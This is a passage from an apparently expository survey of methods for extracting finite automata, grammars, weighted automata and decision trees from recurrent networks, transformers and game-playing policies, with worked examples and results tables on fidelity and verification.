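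Even a small share of disagreement between the automaton and the network matters when an engineer uses the automaton to verify a safety rule. Mayr and colleagues trained a network on the behaviour of a car's cruise control and checked whether it accepts a braking action only if the driver has accelerated since the last braking action. Five of the extracted automata broke the rule, but the network rejected every offending string, so these were false alarms. The extractions took one to two minutes on average.

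They avoided the problem by applying L* directly to the set of strings that the network accepts and the rule forbids. If L* finds any string in this set, the network breaks the rule. If L* returns an empty automaton, violations probably make up at most a fraction ε of strings. For the cruise control, the automaton was empty, and the check took half a second or less on average.

### When no algorithm can settle the question

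*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proved that no method can answer equivalence queries exactly for one broad class of recurrent networks. These networks assign a number to each string, as language models do, and the paper compared them with automata that assign probabilities. They have a single hidden layer and use the activation function ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise.

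The proof depends on an older result that such networks can simulate any computer program if their hidden values have unlimited precision. A single hidden unit can store a stack of bits as the digits of one fraction. Marzouk and de la Higuera use an automaton that generates strings of one repeated symbol, stopping or continuing with probability one half after each symbol. They build a network that simulates a chosen program and gives the same probabilities as the automaton for as long as the program runs. If the program halts, a hidden unit switches on and the probabilities change. The network is therefore equivalent to the automaton exactly when the program runs forever. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program, so no algorithm can decide equivalence either.

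No program can therefore always compute the distance between such a network and an automaton, under any measure of distance, because a distance of zero would mean equivalence. Equivalence on strings up to a given length is decidable, but it is EXP-hard, so no algorithm can always decide it in polynomial time.

If the network's outputs are known to be probabilities that add up to 1 over all strings, however, one can decide whether the network and the automaton differ by more than, say, 0.01 on any string. The procedure lists strings and compares their probabilities until the listed strings account for at least 99% of the total probability under both. Each remaining string then has a probability of at most 0.01 under either, so the two cannot differ by more than 0.01 on it. But the list may be extremely long, and the version of the problem limited to short strings is NP-hard.

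Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has finitely many hidden vectors and is technically a finite automaton. This removes the undecidability but helps little in practice, because fifty hidden values of 32 bits each allow 2^1600 combinations, and the NP-hardness result holds even for networks that need only two bits per value. Marzouk and de la Higuera left open whether equivalence is decidable when a threshold turns the network's numbers into accept or reject.

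### Grammars for nested languages

On balanced brackets, L* produces a series of larger and larger automata, each correct to one more level of nesting. *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yellin and Weiss, 2021) presents an algorithm that looks for the pattern by which each automaton grows out of earlier ones and converts it into a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can refer to themselves. For example, the rule "a balanced string is either empty, or an opening bracket, a balanced string, a closing bracket and another balanced string" covers every depth of nesting.

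Barbot, Bollig and colleagues (2021) extract a grammar directly in *Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning*. Their method applies to visibly pushdown languages, in which each symbol has a fixed role of opening a level, closing one, or doing neither. This covers brackets and much of the syntax of programming languages. Bollig and Khmelnitsky (2021) point out in a comment on the paper that it excludes palindromes, since the same letter has to be remembered in the first half of the string and matched in the second.

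The method turns each well-formed string into a tree. An opening bracket becomes a node with two branches. The left branch holds whatever is inside the brackets, and the right branch starts with the matching closing bracket and continues with the rest of the string. A tree automaton then works from the leaves up, giving each node a state that depends on its symbol and on the states below it. For balanced brackets two states are enough:

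- An empty leaf is in state B, for "balanced".
- A closing bracket above a B is in state C, for "closing bracket, then balanced".
- An opening bracket with B on the left and C on the right is in state B.

The automaton accepts a tree if the top node is in state B and rejects every other combination. In the tree for (()), the inner pair of brackets reduces to B, and so does the outer pair. The same three rules work for a thousand levels of nesting, while an ordinary automaton needs more states for each extra level.

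L* needs little change to learn tree automata. The rows of its table stand for trees, and the columns for larger trees with a gap where a row's tree fits. For equivalence queries, Barbot and colleagues combine random testing with A*, a search that explores the most promising options first. This search uses the hidden states of a recurrent network, so it does not apply to transformers.

da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, removed this restriction in November 2026. They test randomly generated trees, with the same sample-size formula as for strings, and need only the network's accept-or-reject answers. They also noticed a blind spot in the earlier method. It automatically rejects any tree that does not correspond to a well-formed string, without running the network on it, so it cannot discover that a network accepts unbalanced brackets.

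Da Silva and Yovine added a check that also runs the network on those ill-formed strings. Across 15 languages that really were visibly pushdown, none of the 24,228 checks found an accepted string. They then tested a transformer that another researcher had trained on balanced brackets. Using the earlier method's way of handling trees, they extracted the textbook two-rule grammar for balanced brackets, but the transformer had accepted 33 of the 78 ill-formed strings that came up during extraction.

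In a second version, the learner uses these answers instead of discarding them. The transformer accepted the ill-formed string in 9,535 of 12,001 checks, 4,464 with too many closing brackets and 5,071 with too many opening ones. The learner checked only strings that came up during its run, so these counts do not estimate how often the transformer errs on unbalanced strings in general. But a single accepted string of this kind proves that no visibly pushdown grammar with these bracket roles describes the transformer. With the extra answers included, the learned tree automaton had 53 states instead of two.

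## Weighted automata from networks that predict the next symbol

After each prefix, a language model gives a probability for every symbol that could come next and for the string ending there. Multiplying these probabilities along a string gives the probability of the whole string. The model does not accept or reject strings, so a researcher would need a cut-off to extract an accept-or-reject automaton from it, and this would discard most of what the network computes. A cut-off on whole-string probability would also reject nearly all long strings, because the probability shrinks with every symbol.

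A weighted automaton assigns a number to each string. *Approximating probabilistic models as weighted finite automata* (2019) cites a 1997 method by Tiňo and Vojtek for extracting probabilistic machines from recurrent networks. The two main modern methods date from 2018 and 2019.

### Strings as products of matrices

A weighted automaton with r states consists of:

- an initial vector α₀ of r numbers;
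- an r × r matrix M_σ for each symbol σ, whose entry in row i and column j is the weight of moving from state i to state j on that symbol;
- a final vector α∞ of r numbers.

The weight of a string σ₁σ₂…σₘ is the product

α₀ M_σ₁ M_σ₂ … M_σₘ α∞.

Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *TAYSIR Competition*, give an example with two states and the symbols a and b. Its initial vector is (1, 0) and its final vector is (0, 1/4). M_a has the rows (1/2, 1/6) and (0, 1/4), and M_b has the rows (0, 1/3) and (1/4, 1/4). The weight of the string ab takes three multiplications:

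1. (1, 0) times M_a is (1/2, 1/6).
2. (1/2, 1/6) times M_b is (1/24, 5/24).
3. (1/24, 5/24) times the final vector is 5/96, or about 5.2%.

After reading a, the automaton is partly in both states. The 5/24 in step 2 is the sum of the weights of two paths to the second state. One path stays in the first state on a and moves on b (1/2 × 1/3), and the other moves on a and stays on b (1/6 × 1/4). In this automaton, the weights leaving each state and its final weight add up to 1, so the string weights are probabilities. In general, the weights can be any numbers, including negative ones.

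A DFA is the special case in which every matrix row contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A probabilistic DFA (PDFA) is between a DFA and a weighted automaton in generality: from each state, each symbol leads to exactly one next state, and each state has its own table of next-symbol probabilities. PDFAs are easier to read and faster to run than weighted automata, but weighted automata can represent some distributions that no PDFA can.

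Rabusseau, Li and Precup (2019) showed in *Connecting Weighted Automata and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning* that weighted automata and second-order networks, the kind Giles and colleagues used, can compute the same functions on strings if the networks' activation function is linear. Extracting a weighted automaton from an ordinary recurrent network therefore means approximating a nonlinear system with a linear one.

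### The spectral method

*Explaining Black Boxes on Sequential Data using Weighted Automata* (Ayache, Eyraud and Goudian, 2018) extracts the automaton from a table of string weights called a Hankel matrix. The matrix has a row for every prefix and a column for every suffix, and each cell holds the weight of the prefix followed by the suffix. The full matrix is infinite. By a theorem from the 1970s, a weighted automaton can compute a function on strings exactly when the function's Hankel matrix has finite rank, meaning that every row is a linear combination of some finite set of rows. The smallest such automaton has as many states as the rank.

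L* assigns two prefixes to the same state if their rows match. Here, a prefix needs no new state if its row is a weighted sum of rows already in the table.

The method is query-based and has four steps:

1. Choose prefixes and suffixes by sampling strings, for example 800 of each.
2. Use the network to fill the table H, and a further table H_σ for each symbol σ, whose cells hold the weight of the prefix, then σ, then the suffix.
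3. Factorise H into a product PS, where P has r columns and S has r rows. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits a table into components ordered by size, and the method keeps the r largest.
4. Compute the automaton. With ⁺ for the pseudo-inverse, which extends the inverse to tables that are not square, α₀ is the empty prefix's row of H times S⁺, α∞ is P⁺ times the empty suffix's column, and M_σ is P⁺H_σS⁺.

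Suppose a network gives exactly the probabilities of the two-state example. Two prefixes and two suffixes are then enough:

| Prefix | Nothing added | b added |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1/12 |
| a | 1/24 | 5/96 |

Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2. One valid factorisation sets P to the table itself and S to the identity matrix. Step 4 then gives the initial vector (0, 1/12) and the final vector (1, 0). M_a has the rows (1/8, −3/32) and (1/2, 5/8), and M_b has the rows (0, 1/12) and (1, 1/4). This automaton gives every string the same weight as the original does, including 5/96 for ab. But its entries are no longer probabilities, and one of them is negative, so an automaton from the spectral method can be hard to read even when it matches the network perfectly.

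If the table contains errors, or r is too small, whole strings can also receive negative weights. Ayache and colleagues treat these as probabilities of zero. On data about truck fuel consumption, more than 40% of the strings received negative weights when r was large, though they argue that the network gave those strings extremely low probabilities anyway.

Their main test used 48 artificial problems from an earlier competition, with alphabets of 4 to 23 symbols. They trained a network with two GRU layers on each problem and compared it with the extracted automata on two measures. One was perplexity, which measures how badly a model's probabilities fit a set of strings, so lower is better. Their results table for the competition's test strings covers 47 problems, and on 45 of them the network's perplexity was 0.93 to 1.05 times the automaton's.

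The other measure is a ranking score called NDCG, which compares the two models' rankings of the most likely next symbols. It takes the automaton's top k symbols, divides the network's probability for the n-th by log₂(n + 1), and adds up the results. It then divides this sum by the highest sum any ranking could give. If the network's probabilities are 0.5 for b and 0.3 for a, and the automaton ranks a first and b second, the score for k = 2 is 0.89. With k = 5, 28 of the 47 automata scored above 0.9 and 35 above 0.8, and the lowest score was 0.44.

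Similar perplexity does not guarantee similar predictions. On problem 34, the perplexity ratio was 0.999, but the ranking score was only 0.57. The figures are somewhat optimistic because each comes from the settings that did best on the same test strings. *Distillation of Weighted Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks using a Spectral Approach* (Eyraud and Ayache, 2020) extended the tests to 62 datasets and again found good approximations.

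### L* with a tolerance

*Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2019) adapts L* to extract PDFAs. The original L* would fail on a language model because the network can give a slightly different distribution after every prefix, and the algorithm would create a new state for each one.

Their version treats two rows of the table as matching if their corresponding entries differ by at most a tolerance t, usually 0.1. Each cell holds the probability of a string's last symbol given the symbols before it. Whole-string probabilities would not work, because they are all close to zero for long strings, so every row would match.

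Matching rows within a tolerance is not transitive, unlike the exact matching in L*, so the rows do not fall into groups by themselves. For example, if three prefixes give the next symbol b probabilities of 0.40, 0.48 and 0.56, the second can match both of the others even though the first and third, which differ by 0.16, do not match each other. Rounding the probabilities to fixed intervals would restore transitivity, but it would separate nearly equal values on either side of a boundary.

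Weiss and colleagues instead look for groups that meet two conditions. All members of a group must match one another, and reading the same symbol from any of them must lead to the same next group. They start with a rough grouping and split it in three passes:

1. Split any group whose members lead to different groups on the same symbol.
2. Split the groups until all members of each match one another.
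3. Repeat the first pass, because the second may have separated prefixes that other groups lead to.

The third pass cannot undo the second, since splitting a group of matching prefixes leaves smaller groups whose members still match. The process always ends, at worst with every prefix in its own group. Each group becomes a state, whose probabilities are averages over the group's prefixes, with more weight on the more likely ones.

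To answer an equivalence query, the method samples up to 500 strings from the network and the automaton and looks for a prefix after which their next-symbol probabilities differ by more than t. The user can stop the algorithm at any time, and the automaton's next-symbol probabilities will still be within t of the network's on every prefix in the table, though perhaps not on other prefixes.

If the tolerance is too large, the extracted automaton can fail to capture anything the network has learned. On one network, t = 0.1 produced an automaton with a single state. It passed the equivalence query even though its most likely next symbol differed from the network's in 37.6% of cases. With t = 0.05 and no lower limit on the probability of the strings it considered, the algorithm found 152 states and the disagreement fell to 9.3%.

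This share of differing top predictions is called the word error rate, and subtracting it from 100% gives the fidelity of the top prediction. Weiss and colleagues compared their method on two-layer LSTMs with the spectral method and with n-grams. An n-gram model predicts the next symbol from the last n − 1 symbols, using counts from strings that the network generated. These are some of the word error rates:

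| Network's training data | L* with tolerance | Spectral | n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle of nine states | 0% | 0% | 12.9% |
| Artificial, 20 symbols | 9.3% | 31.9% | 33.7% |
| English verbs, letter by letter | 30.1% | 45.3% | 9.9% |
| Software | 59.3% | 70.5% | 28.5% |
| Biological sequences | 65.1% | 84.5% | 34.8% |

On the nine-state cycle, the tolerant L* recovered the exact structure in 15 seconds. An n-gram cannot do this, because the current position in the cycle can depend on symbols from arbitrarily far back. On real data, the n-grams matched the networks clearly better than L*, which stopped at its limit of 5,000 prefixes with an automaton of almost 5,000 states. An n-gram is itself a simple PDFA whose states are the most recent symbols, but the best one for English verbs had 186,601 table entries, too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

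### Using hidden states to find counterexamples

*Weighted Automata Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks via Regression on State Spaces* (Okudono, Waga and colleagues, 2019) combines the linear view of the Hankel matrix with L*'s search for counterexamples. It uses regression to learn a map from the network's hidden state to the vector of state weights in the proposed automaton. The search uses this map to find strings that lead to regions it has hardly explored, and tries those strings first.

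They tested it on LSTMs that had learned to imitate random weighted automata with 10 to 20 states, whose outputs lay between 0 and 1. One version had a mean squared error of 0.00044, or a typical error of about 0.02. Trying strings in order of length did equally well when given about the same time, nearly two hours on average. The regression had a clearer advantage when certain patterns never occurred in the network's training strings.

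The extracted automata ran about 1,300 times faster than the networks. But they captured only one or two levels of nesting when Okudono and colleagues trained a network to score strings by how deeply their brackets nest. The number of levels depended on how thorough the search was.

### Twenty thousand words

All these experiments used small alphabets. The spectral method needs a separate table for each symbol, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 800 prefixes and 800 suffixes, it would have to fill about 32 billion cells. L* has a similar problem because it extends every prefix by every symbol.

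*Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages* (Wei, Zhang and Sun, 2022) therefore went back to clustering. Its two networks are LSTMs that classify text rather than predict the next word. One sorts news titles into seven topics and the other detects toxic comments. The method records the network's class probabilities after each word and groups them with k-means into 40 states for the news titles and 20 for the comments. For each word, it then counts how often the network moves from one state to another and converts the counts into a matrix of probabilities.

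Most of these matrices are nearly empty. The news data contain 20,317 different words but only 205,927 words in total, and the researchers estimate that half the vocabulary occurs about twice or less. A word that occurs twice can fill at most two of the 40 rows in its matrix, so the automaton has no information about the word's effect in the remaining states.

Wei, Zhang and Sun fill a missing row partly from the word's effect in other states, with more weight on states whose class probabilities are similar. The rest of the row keeps the automaton where it is, because many words barely affect the classification. They also give every word some extra chance of leaving the state unchanged, which preserves information from earlier in the sentence. Finally, they run the network on altered sentences, with some words replaced by synonyms or by an "unknown word" symbol, to observe more transitions.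 An expanded version of the work, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, reports the fidelity after each addition:

| Method | News titles | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rows left at zero | 26% | 57% |
| Missing rows spread evenly over all states | 60% | 86% |
| Missing rows filled from similar states | 80% | 91% |
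| Extra chance of staying added | 82% | 92% |
| Altered sentences added | 84% | 94% |

The final automata still disagreed with the networks on 16% of news titles and 6% of comments. Adding the extra chance of staying improved the predicted labels but made the probabilities less similar to the networks'. On news titles, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical, rose from 0.10 to 0.13. Using the altered sentences lowered it to 0.12.

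The automaton is hard to read even with only 40 states, because it has a 40 × 40 matrix for each of 20,317 words, or about 32 million numbers in total. The researchers describe the transition rules as hard to grasp at this scale. They use the matrices mainly to compare words, since two words with similar matrices have similar effects on the network.

### The TAYSIR competition

These methods were hard to compare because each group trained its own networks. In spring 2023, the TAYSIR competition gave all contestants the same networks. One track had 11 networks that classify strings as accepted or rejected, trained on artificial languages and on protein sequences. The other had 10 language models, trained on artificial data, English verbs, software and biological sequences. Most of the networks were recurrent, but each track included one transformer. Contestants could submit any simpler model,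 and seven teams did so.

Half of the score depended on how closely the submission matched the network, a quarter on its memory use and a quarter on its running time, both relative to the network's. For classifiers, the organisers measured closeness by the share of strings on which the submission and the network disagreed. For language models, they used the mean squared difference between outputs, multiplied by a constant because the differences were small. This measure is lenient, since most strings have a probability near zero and a model that outputs zero for all of them would be only slightly off on each.

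Teams matched six of the classifiers almost perfectly, including the single-layer transformer. Memory use then decided the ranking on those tasks, although an empty program already took about 120 megabytes in the organisers' setup. On one protein task, the winner, the runner-up and the organisers' baseline all disagreed with the network on exactly 32.69795% of sequences, most likely because each gave every sequence the same answer. A submission that matched the network slightly more often came third because it used more memory and time.

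The overall winners of the competition, a team that included Aichernig, used only the networks' outputs. They learned automata from queries, as L* does, and searched for counterexamples by testing. They came first on nine of the ten language models. The runners-up, Garat, Iturbide and colleagues, also learned DFAs and PDFAs from queries, and came first on the tenth. Both teams beat the organisers' baseline, a simple version of the spectral method, on every language model. However, the organisers had left out networks on which their baselines did perfectly, so the comparison somewhat understates what the spectral method can do.

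The transformer in this track had eight layers and was trained on English verbs. The winners' scaled error on it was 0.144, compared with 0.200 for the baseline. This was their smallest relative improvement on any of the ten networks.

### Automata from transformers

Query-based methods work on transformers without changes, but methods that use hidden states do not, because a transformer has no single state that it updates from symbol to symbol. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, get around this with a stand-in. They worked with small versions of BERT, a type of transformer often used for classification, which adds a special marker to the string and classifies the string from the marker's final vector. The method has three steps:

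1. Train the transformer to recognise a regular language.
2. Train a recurrent network to give the same answers as the transformer and to end each string with a hidden state close to the marker's final vector. Both vectors have 32 numbers, and the recurrent network reuses the transformer's final classification layer.
3. Extract a DFA from the recurrent network with L* and the refinement method that Weiss and colleagues had developed for accept-or-reject networks.

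The extracted automaton has no weights. Of 16 languages, the transformer learned 11 well. The automaton matched it on every test string for eight of these, and on 95% to 99% for the other three. On the remaining five languages, the transformer's accuracy was close to chance. The automaton matched it on 69% to 76% of test strings for four of these, and on 99.6% for the fifth, which is based on even and odd counts.

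That last figure is puzzling, because the stand-in agreed with the transformer on only 49.9% of strings. An automaton learned from the stand-in should not match the transformer so much better than the stand-in does. The same happened to a lesser degree on the sixth Tomita grammar, where agreement rose from 53% for the stand-in to 76% for the automaton.

Zhang and colleagues call their method the first to extract automata from transformers, though TAYSIR's contestants had done so a year earlier. On languages that the transformer had not fully learned, the extracted automata had around 30 states, while the correct ones typically have fewer than ten. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the transformer memorised particular sequences instead of learning the rule, but the extra states could equally come from the stand-in or from L*'s sensitivity to noise.

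## State machines and trees from game-playing networks

Researchers who extract an automaton from a network trained on a Tomita grammar can check it against the grammar's known automaton. For a network that plays a video game or balances a pole, nobody knows in advance what the right automaton is, or whether a small one exists. These networks also take images or sensor readings as input, so there is no predefined alphabet.

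A game-playing network computes a policy, a rule for choosing an action at every step. It usually learns the policy by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase the total reward from the network's actions. Researchers tend to judge an extracted policy by its average score in the game, a measure closer to accuracy than to fidelity.

### Moore machines from Atari players

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extract Moore machines from recurrent policies. A Moore machine is a finite automaton in which every state has an output, here an action, instead of an accept-or-reject label. The method has seven steps:

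1. Train a recurrent policy. For Atari games, several layers turn each 80 × 80 image into a vector of features, and a GRU with 32 hidden units provides the memory.
2. Run the policy and record its feature vectors and hidden states. Some actions are random, to add variety.
3. Train one autoencoder on the features and another on the hidden states. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from the code. Here, every unit of the code rounds its value to −1, 0 or 1.
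4. Insert both autoencoders into the policy, so that the features and the hidden state have to pass through the codes.
5. If the score drops, fine-tune the combined network to give the same action probabilities as the original.
6. Run the combined network again. Each distinct hidden code becomes a state, each distinct feature code becomes an observation symbol, and a table records the transitions.
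7. Minimise the machine, and merge symbols that have the same effect everywhere.

The usual activation function, tanh, is steep around zero, so code units using it would rarely output values near zero. Koul and colleagues instead use 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x), whose slope at zero is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. A code of 64 three-valued units has about 3 × 10^30 possible values, but the networks used fewer than 3,000 of them.

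On artificial tasks with a known answer, the method found the exact machine in 11 of 12 settings. On the Tomita grammars, a 16-unit code gave the smallest automaton for every grammar except the sixth. These are the Atari results with the smallest codes:

| Game | Network's score | Score after insertion | Score after fine-tuning | States / symbols | States / symbols, minimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
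| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 380 / 374 | 4 / 12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | not needed | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | not needed | 49 / 1 | 33 / 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94 | 100 | 1,173 / 1,167 | 13 / 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 32 | 423 | 1,898 / 1,874 | 8 / 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 520 | 1,335 | 1,495 / 1,502 | 8 / 29 |

The Breakout machine loses points because it never presses the fire button after clearing the first board, which the player must do to continue. The autoencoders had reconstructed such rare moments poorly.

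Two of the policies ignore the screen. The Freeway player always moves up, and the Bowling player performs a fixed sequence of actions and then repeats a loop. The Pong machine appears to rely only on the current observation. It needs no memory because each observation symbol leads to the same state, whatever state the machine was in before.

### Reading the machine before minimising it

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) argue in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that the minimised machines are a poor guide to how a policy works. Minimisation merges states without regard to what they mean, and a single state of the Pong machine covered game situations that a person would see as unrelated. Gaps in the transition table probably make this worse. With 380 states and 374 symbols, most symbols can have occurred in only one or two states, which leaves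 few recorded transitions to prevent a merger.

Danesh and colleagues therefore keep the full machine and simplify the drawing. They draw each unbranched chain of states as a single arrow, which leaves the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. One Bowling machine had 630 states but only five decision points.

They then test whether each decision matters. Starting with the least used branch at a decision point, they redirect it to the most used one and run the machine again. If the score holds up, they remove the branch for good. The table gives results for three control tasks and two of the seven Atari games:

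| Task | States / symbols | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | Score | Score after pruning | Score if minimised instead (states) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 7 / 18 | 6 | 2 | 500 | 500 | 500 (3) |
| Acrobot | 12 / 38 | 9 | 2 | −77.1 | −80.7 | −80 (3) |
| Lunar Lander | 1,389 / 1,437 | 249 | 230 | 204.9 | 197.3 | 147 (19) |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 895 / 876 | 34 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,080 | 3,060 (9) |
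| Space Invaders | 1,914 / 1,852 | 35 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 | 1,820 (11) |

No decision points remained in any of the seven Atari games, so a fixed list of actions could replace each policy without losing points. In Pong, the only real decision depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, and either choice won the point. The result was the same for players trained with a stronger algorithm, one of which scored about 381,000 on Seaquest instead of 2,580.

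Koul and colleagues had concluded that a Pong policy needs no memory, and Danesh and colleagues found that such a policy needs no observations. Both can be true because the games in these experiments had no randomness. If the same actions always produce the same pictures, either the picture or the number of steps so far is enough to determine the next action. Neither result shows how the network would respond to a picture it had never seen. A pruned machine also follows a different policy from the network, even when both earn the same score.

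The control tasks start from random positions, so observations matter more. The pruned CartPole machine is easy to read. It pushes left until the pole's velocity passes a threshold, then pushes right until velocity and angle together trigger a switch back. The Lunar Lander machine remained too large to summarise. In Atari games with added randomness, different runs passed through mostly different states. Danesh and colleagues could not tell whether their method was too crude or the networks had stored many separate action patterns.

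### How small errors compound

Once an extracted policy leaves the original network's path, its mistakes can build up. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal argument for this. Suppose the extracted policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step and never gets back on track. The first mistake comes at step t with probability

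ε(1 − ε)^(t−1),

and it spoils the remaining H − t + 1 steps of a task with H steps. While mistakes are rare, the expected loss is roughly εH²/2. With ε at 1%, a task of 10 steps loses about 0.5 steps on average and a task of 100 steps loses about 37. Fidelity measured on the original network's runs would be 99% in both cases.

This is the worst case, and a policy that can recover from mistakes loses much less. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) reports that task length need not matter in some settings with a finite choice of actions, if training uses a suitable measure of error.

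Errors can be much worse when actions are continuous, such as the force on a robot's joint. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that damps disturbances by itself. Their proof for such stable systems covers smooth policies learned only from recordings, so it does not directly cover trees, whose outputs jump from one value to another. In unstable systems, however, no method that relies on recordings alone can avoid the exponential growth.

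Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced the standard remedy, DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner controls the system, the expert labels every state the learner reaches with the right action, and these examples are added to the training data. Labeling is laborious for a human expert, but a trained network can label as many states as needed.

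### VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted DAgger to extract decision trees. Their algorithm, VIPER, queries the network as TREPAN does, but takes its inputs from actual play. It also gives more weight to states where a wrong action would be costly. The weight of a state s is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where the minimum is over all actions a. V(s) is the future reward from following the network, and Q(s, a) is the future reward from taking action a first and following the network afterwards. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible mistake in that state. If every action is equally good, it is zero.

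VIPER then works as follows:

1. Let the network play, and record the states it visits and its actions.
2. Draw a training set from the recorded states in proportion to their weights, and fit a tree to it.
3. Let the tree play, and add the states it visits, labelled with the actions the network would have taken.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and return the tree that performs best. For Atari Pong, there were 80 rounds with ten games in each.

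An example from Bastani and colleagues shows why simple agreement with the network is a bad guide to how well a policy performs. In a small version, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. Nine steps to the left is a side door to a reward of 33, and ten steps to the right is a reward of 32.5. The network sends the agent left and through the door. A policy that always goes left agrees with the network on 10 of its 11 moves but misses the door and earns nothing, while a policy that always goes right agrees on only 1 of 11 and earns 32.5. Weighting each disagreement by the reward it loses ranks the two policies correctly.

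| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly. The Pong network took images as input, but the tree received a few numbers, such as the ball's position and velocity, so it did not have to extract them from the screen.

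### What the proofs cover

Toy Pong replaces the opponent with a wall. Bastani and colleagues set out to prove that the tree never misses the ball. They needed to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies after each return. The tree divides the possible situations into regions, and the ball and paddle follow linear equations within each one. The claim is therefore a combination of linear inequalities, and a program called Z3 can search for a starting position that violates it.

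Z3 found a case in which the tree could fail. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The tree had the same perfect score as the original network in ordinary play, but the network did not fail in this case.

Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix the failure either by adding a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the problem region or by making the paddle slightly longer. Z3 then proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The proof applies only to the repaired tree, so the network could still fail.

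The other proofs were narrower. For cart-pole, Z3 used a linear approximation of the physics to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps. Neither the cart-pole network nor its tree was stable in the engineering sense of settling at the target position. To get a provably stable tree, the researchers had to extract one from a conventional controller.

"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" proves only local robustness for its Atari Pong tree, because no equations for the game were available. It calculates how far the inputs could change at each of five game states before the tree chose another action, which took under three seconds per state. For a network with the same inputs, a specialised verification program took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

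### Larger tasks

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) questions whether VIPER's trees are readable, arguing that anyone can look up the conditions behind one action but nobody can work through a deep tree by hand. Recent trees for complex tasks still have thousands of nodes. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) describes trees with 50 input features that have about 1,800 internal nodes at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20. It measures fidelity on held-out examples from recorded episodes, which would not reveal errors that build up once the trees are in control.

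In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) tested how well small policies can perform. They extracted about 40,000 of them, including trees, linear formulas and tiny networks, and wrote them out as plain Python. In one of the tasks, Mountain Car, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. One program for this task computes three linear formulas from the car's position and velocity and takes the action with the highest value. Near the bottom of the valley, the program mostly pushes left if the car is already rolling left, and right otherwise.

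The small policies almost always matched the networks on classic control tasks like this one. On simulated robots and Atari games, they fell short on average, even though the Atari policies received lists of object positions instead of images. Some solved Pong (20 input numbers), where 14 points counted as solved, but none solved Seaquest (180 input numbers). All the trees were smaller than VIPER's 769-node tree, so larger ones might do better. Extraction with DAgger worked better than training only on the network's own runs, which fits the theory of compounding errors.

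Extracted trees can score well below the network even on simple-looking tasks. *DiPRL* (2026) retested VIPER and found that its trees matched the network on CartPole but scored 164 on Lunar Lander, compared with the network's 283. On DoorKey, where an agent must find a key and open a door, the trees scored 0.55 and the network scored 0.97.

When the input is an image, a tree needs features to test, and these may come from another network. *ReShap* (2026) describes trees for Atari players that test 16 features computed by the image-processing layers. A reader can follow the branches but may not know what any of the features mean. For players that only used one action, the tree shrank to a single leaf, much like Koul and colleagues' Freeway machine.

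In one sense, state machines have been extracted for larger problems than trees have. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues extract controllers for planning problems in which the agent sees only part of the situation (*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They object that Koul and colleagues' codes allow exponentially many memory states and cannot represent random changes of memory. They instead train a second network to imitate the original network's actions while storing its memory as one of a fixed number of states. A table can then replace the second network.

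The largest problem involved a drone and had 520,000 possible situations. The recurrent policy reached the goal with an estimated probability of 0.61, compared with 0.58 for a controller with three memory states and 0.40 for a leading planning program. The controller's probability is exact because a verification program can calculate it from the controller's table and the known rules of the problem.

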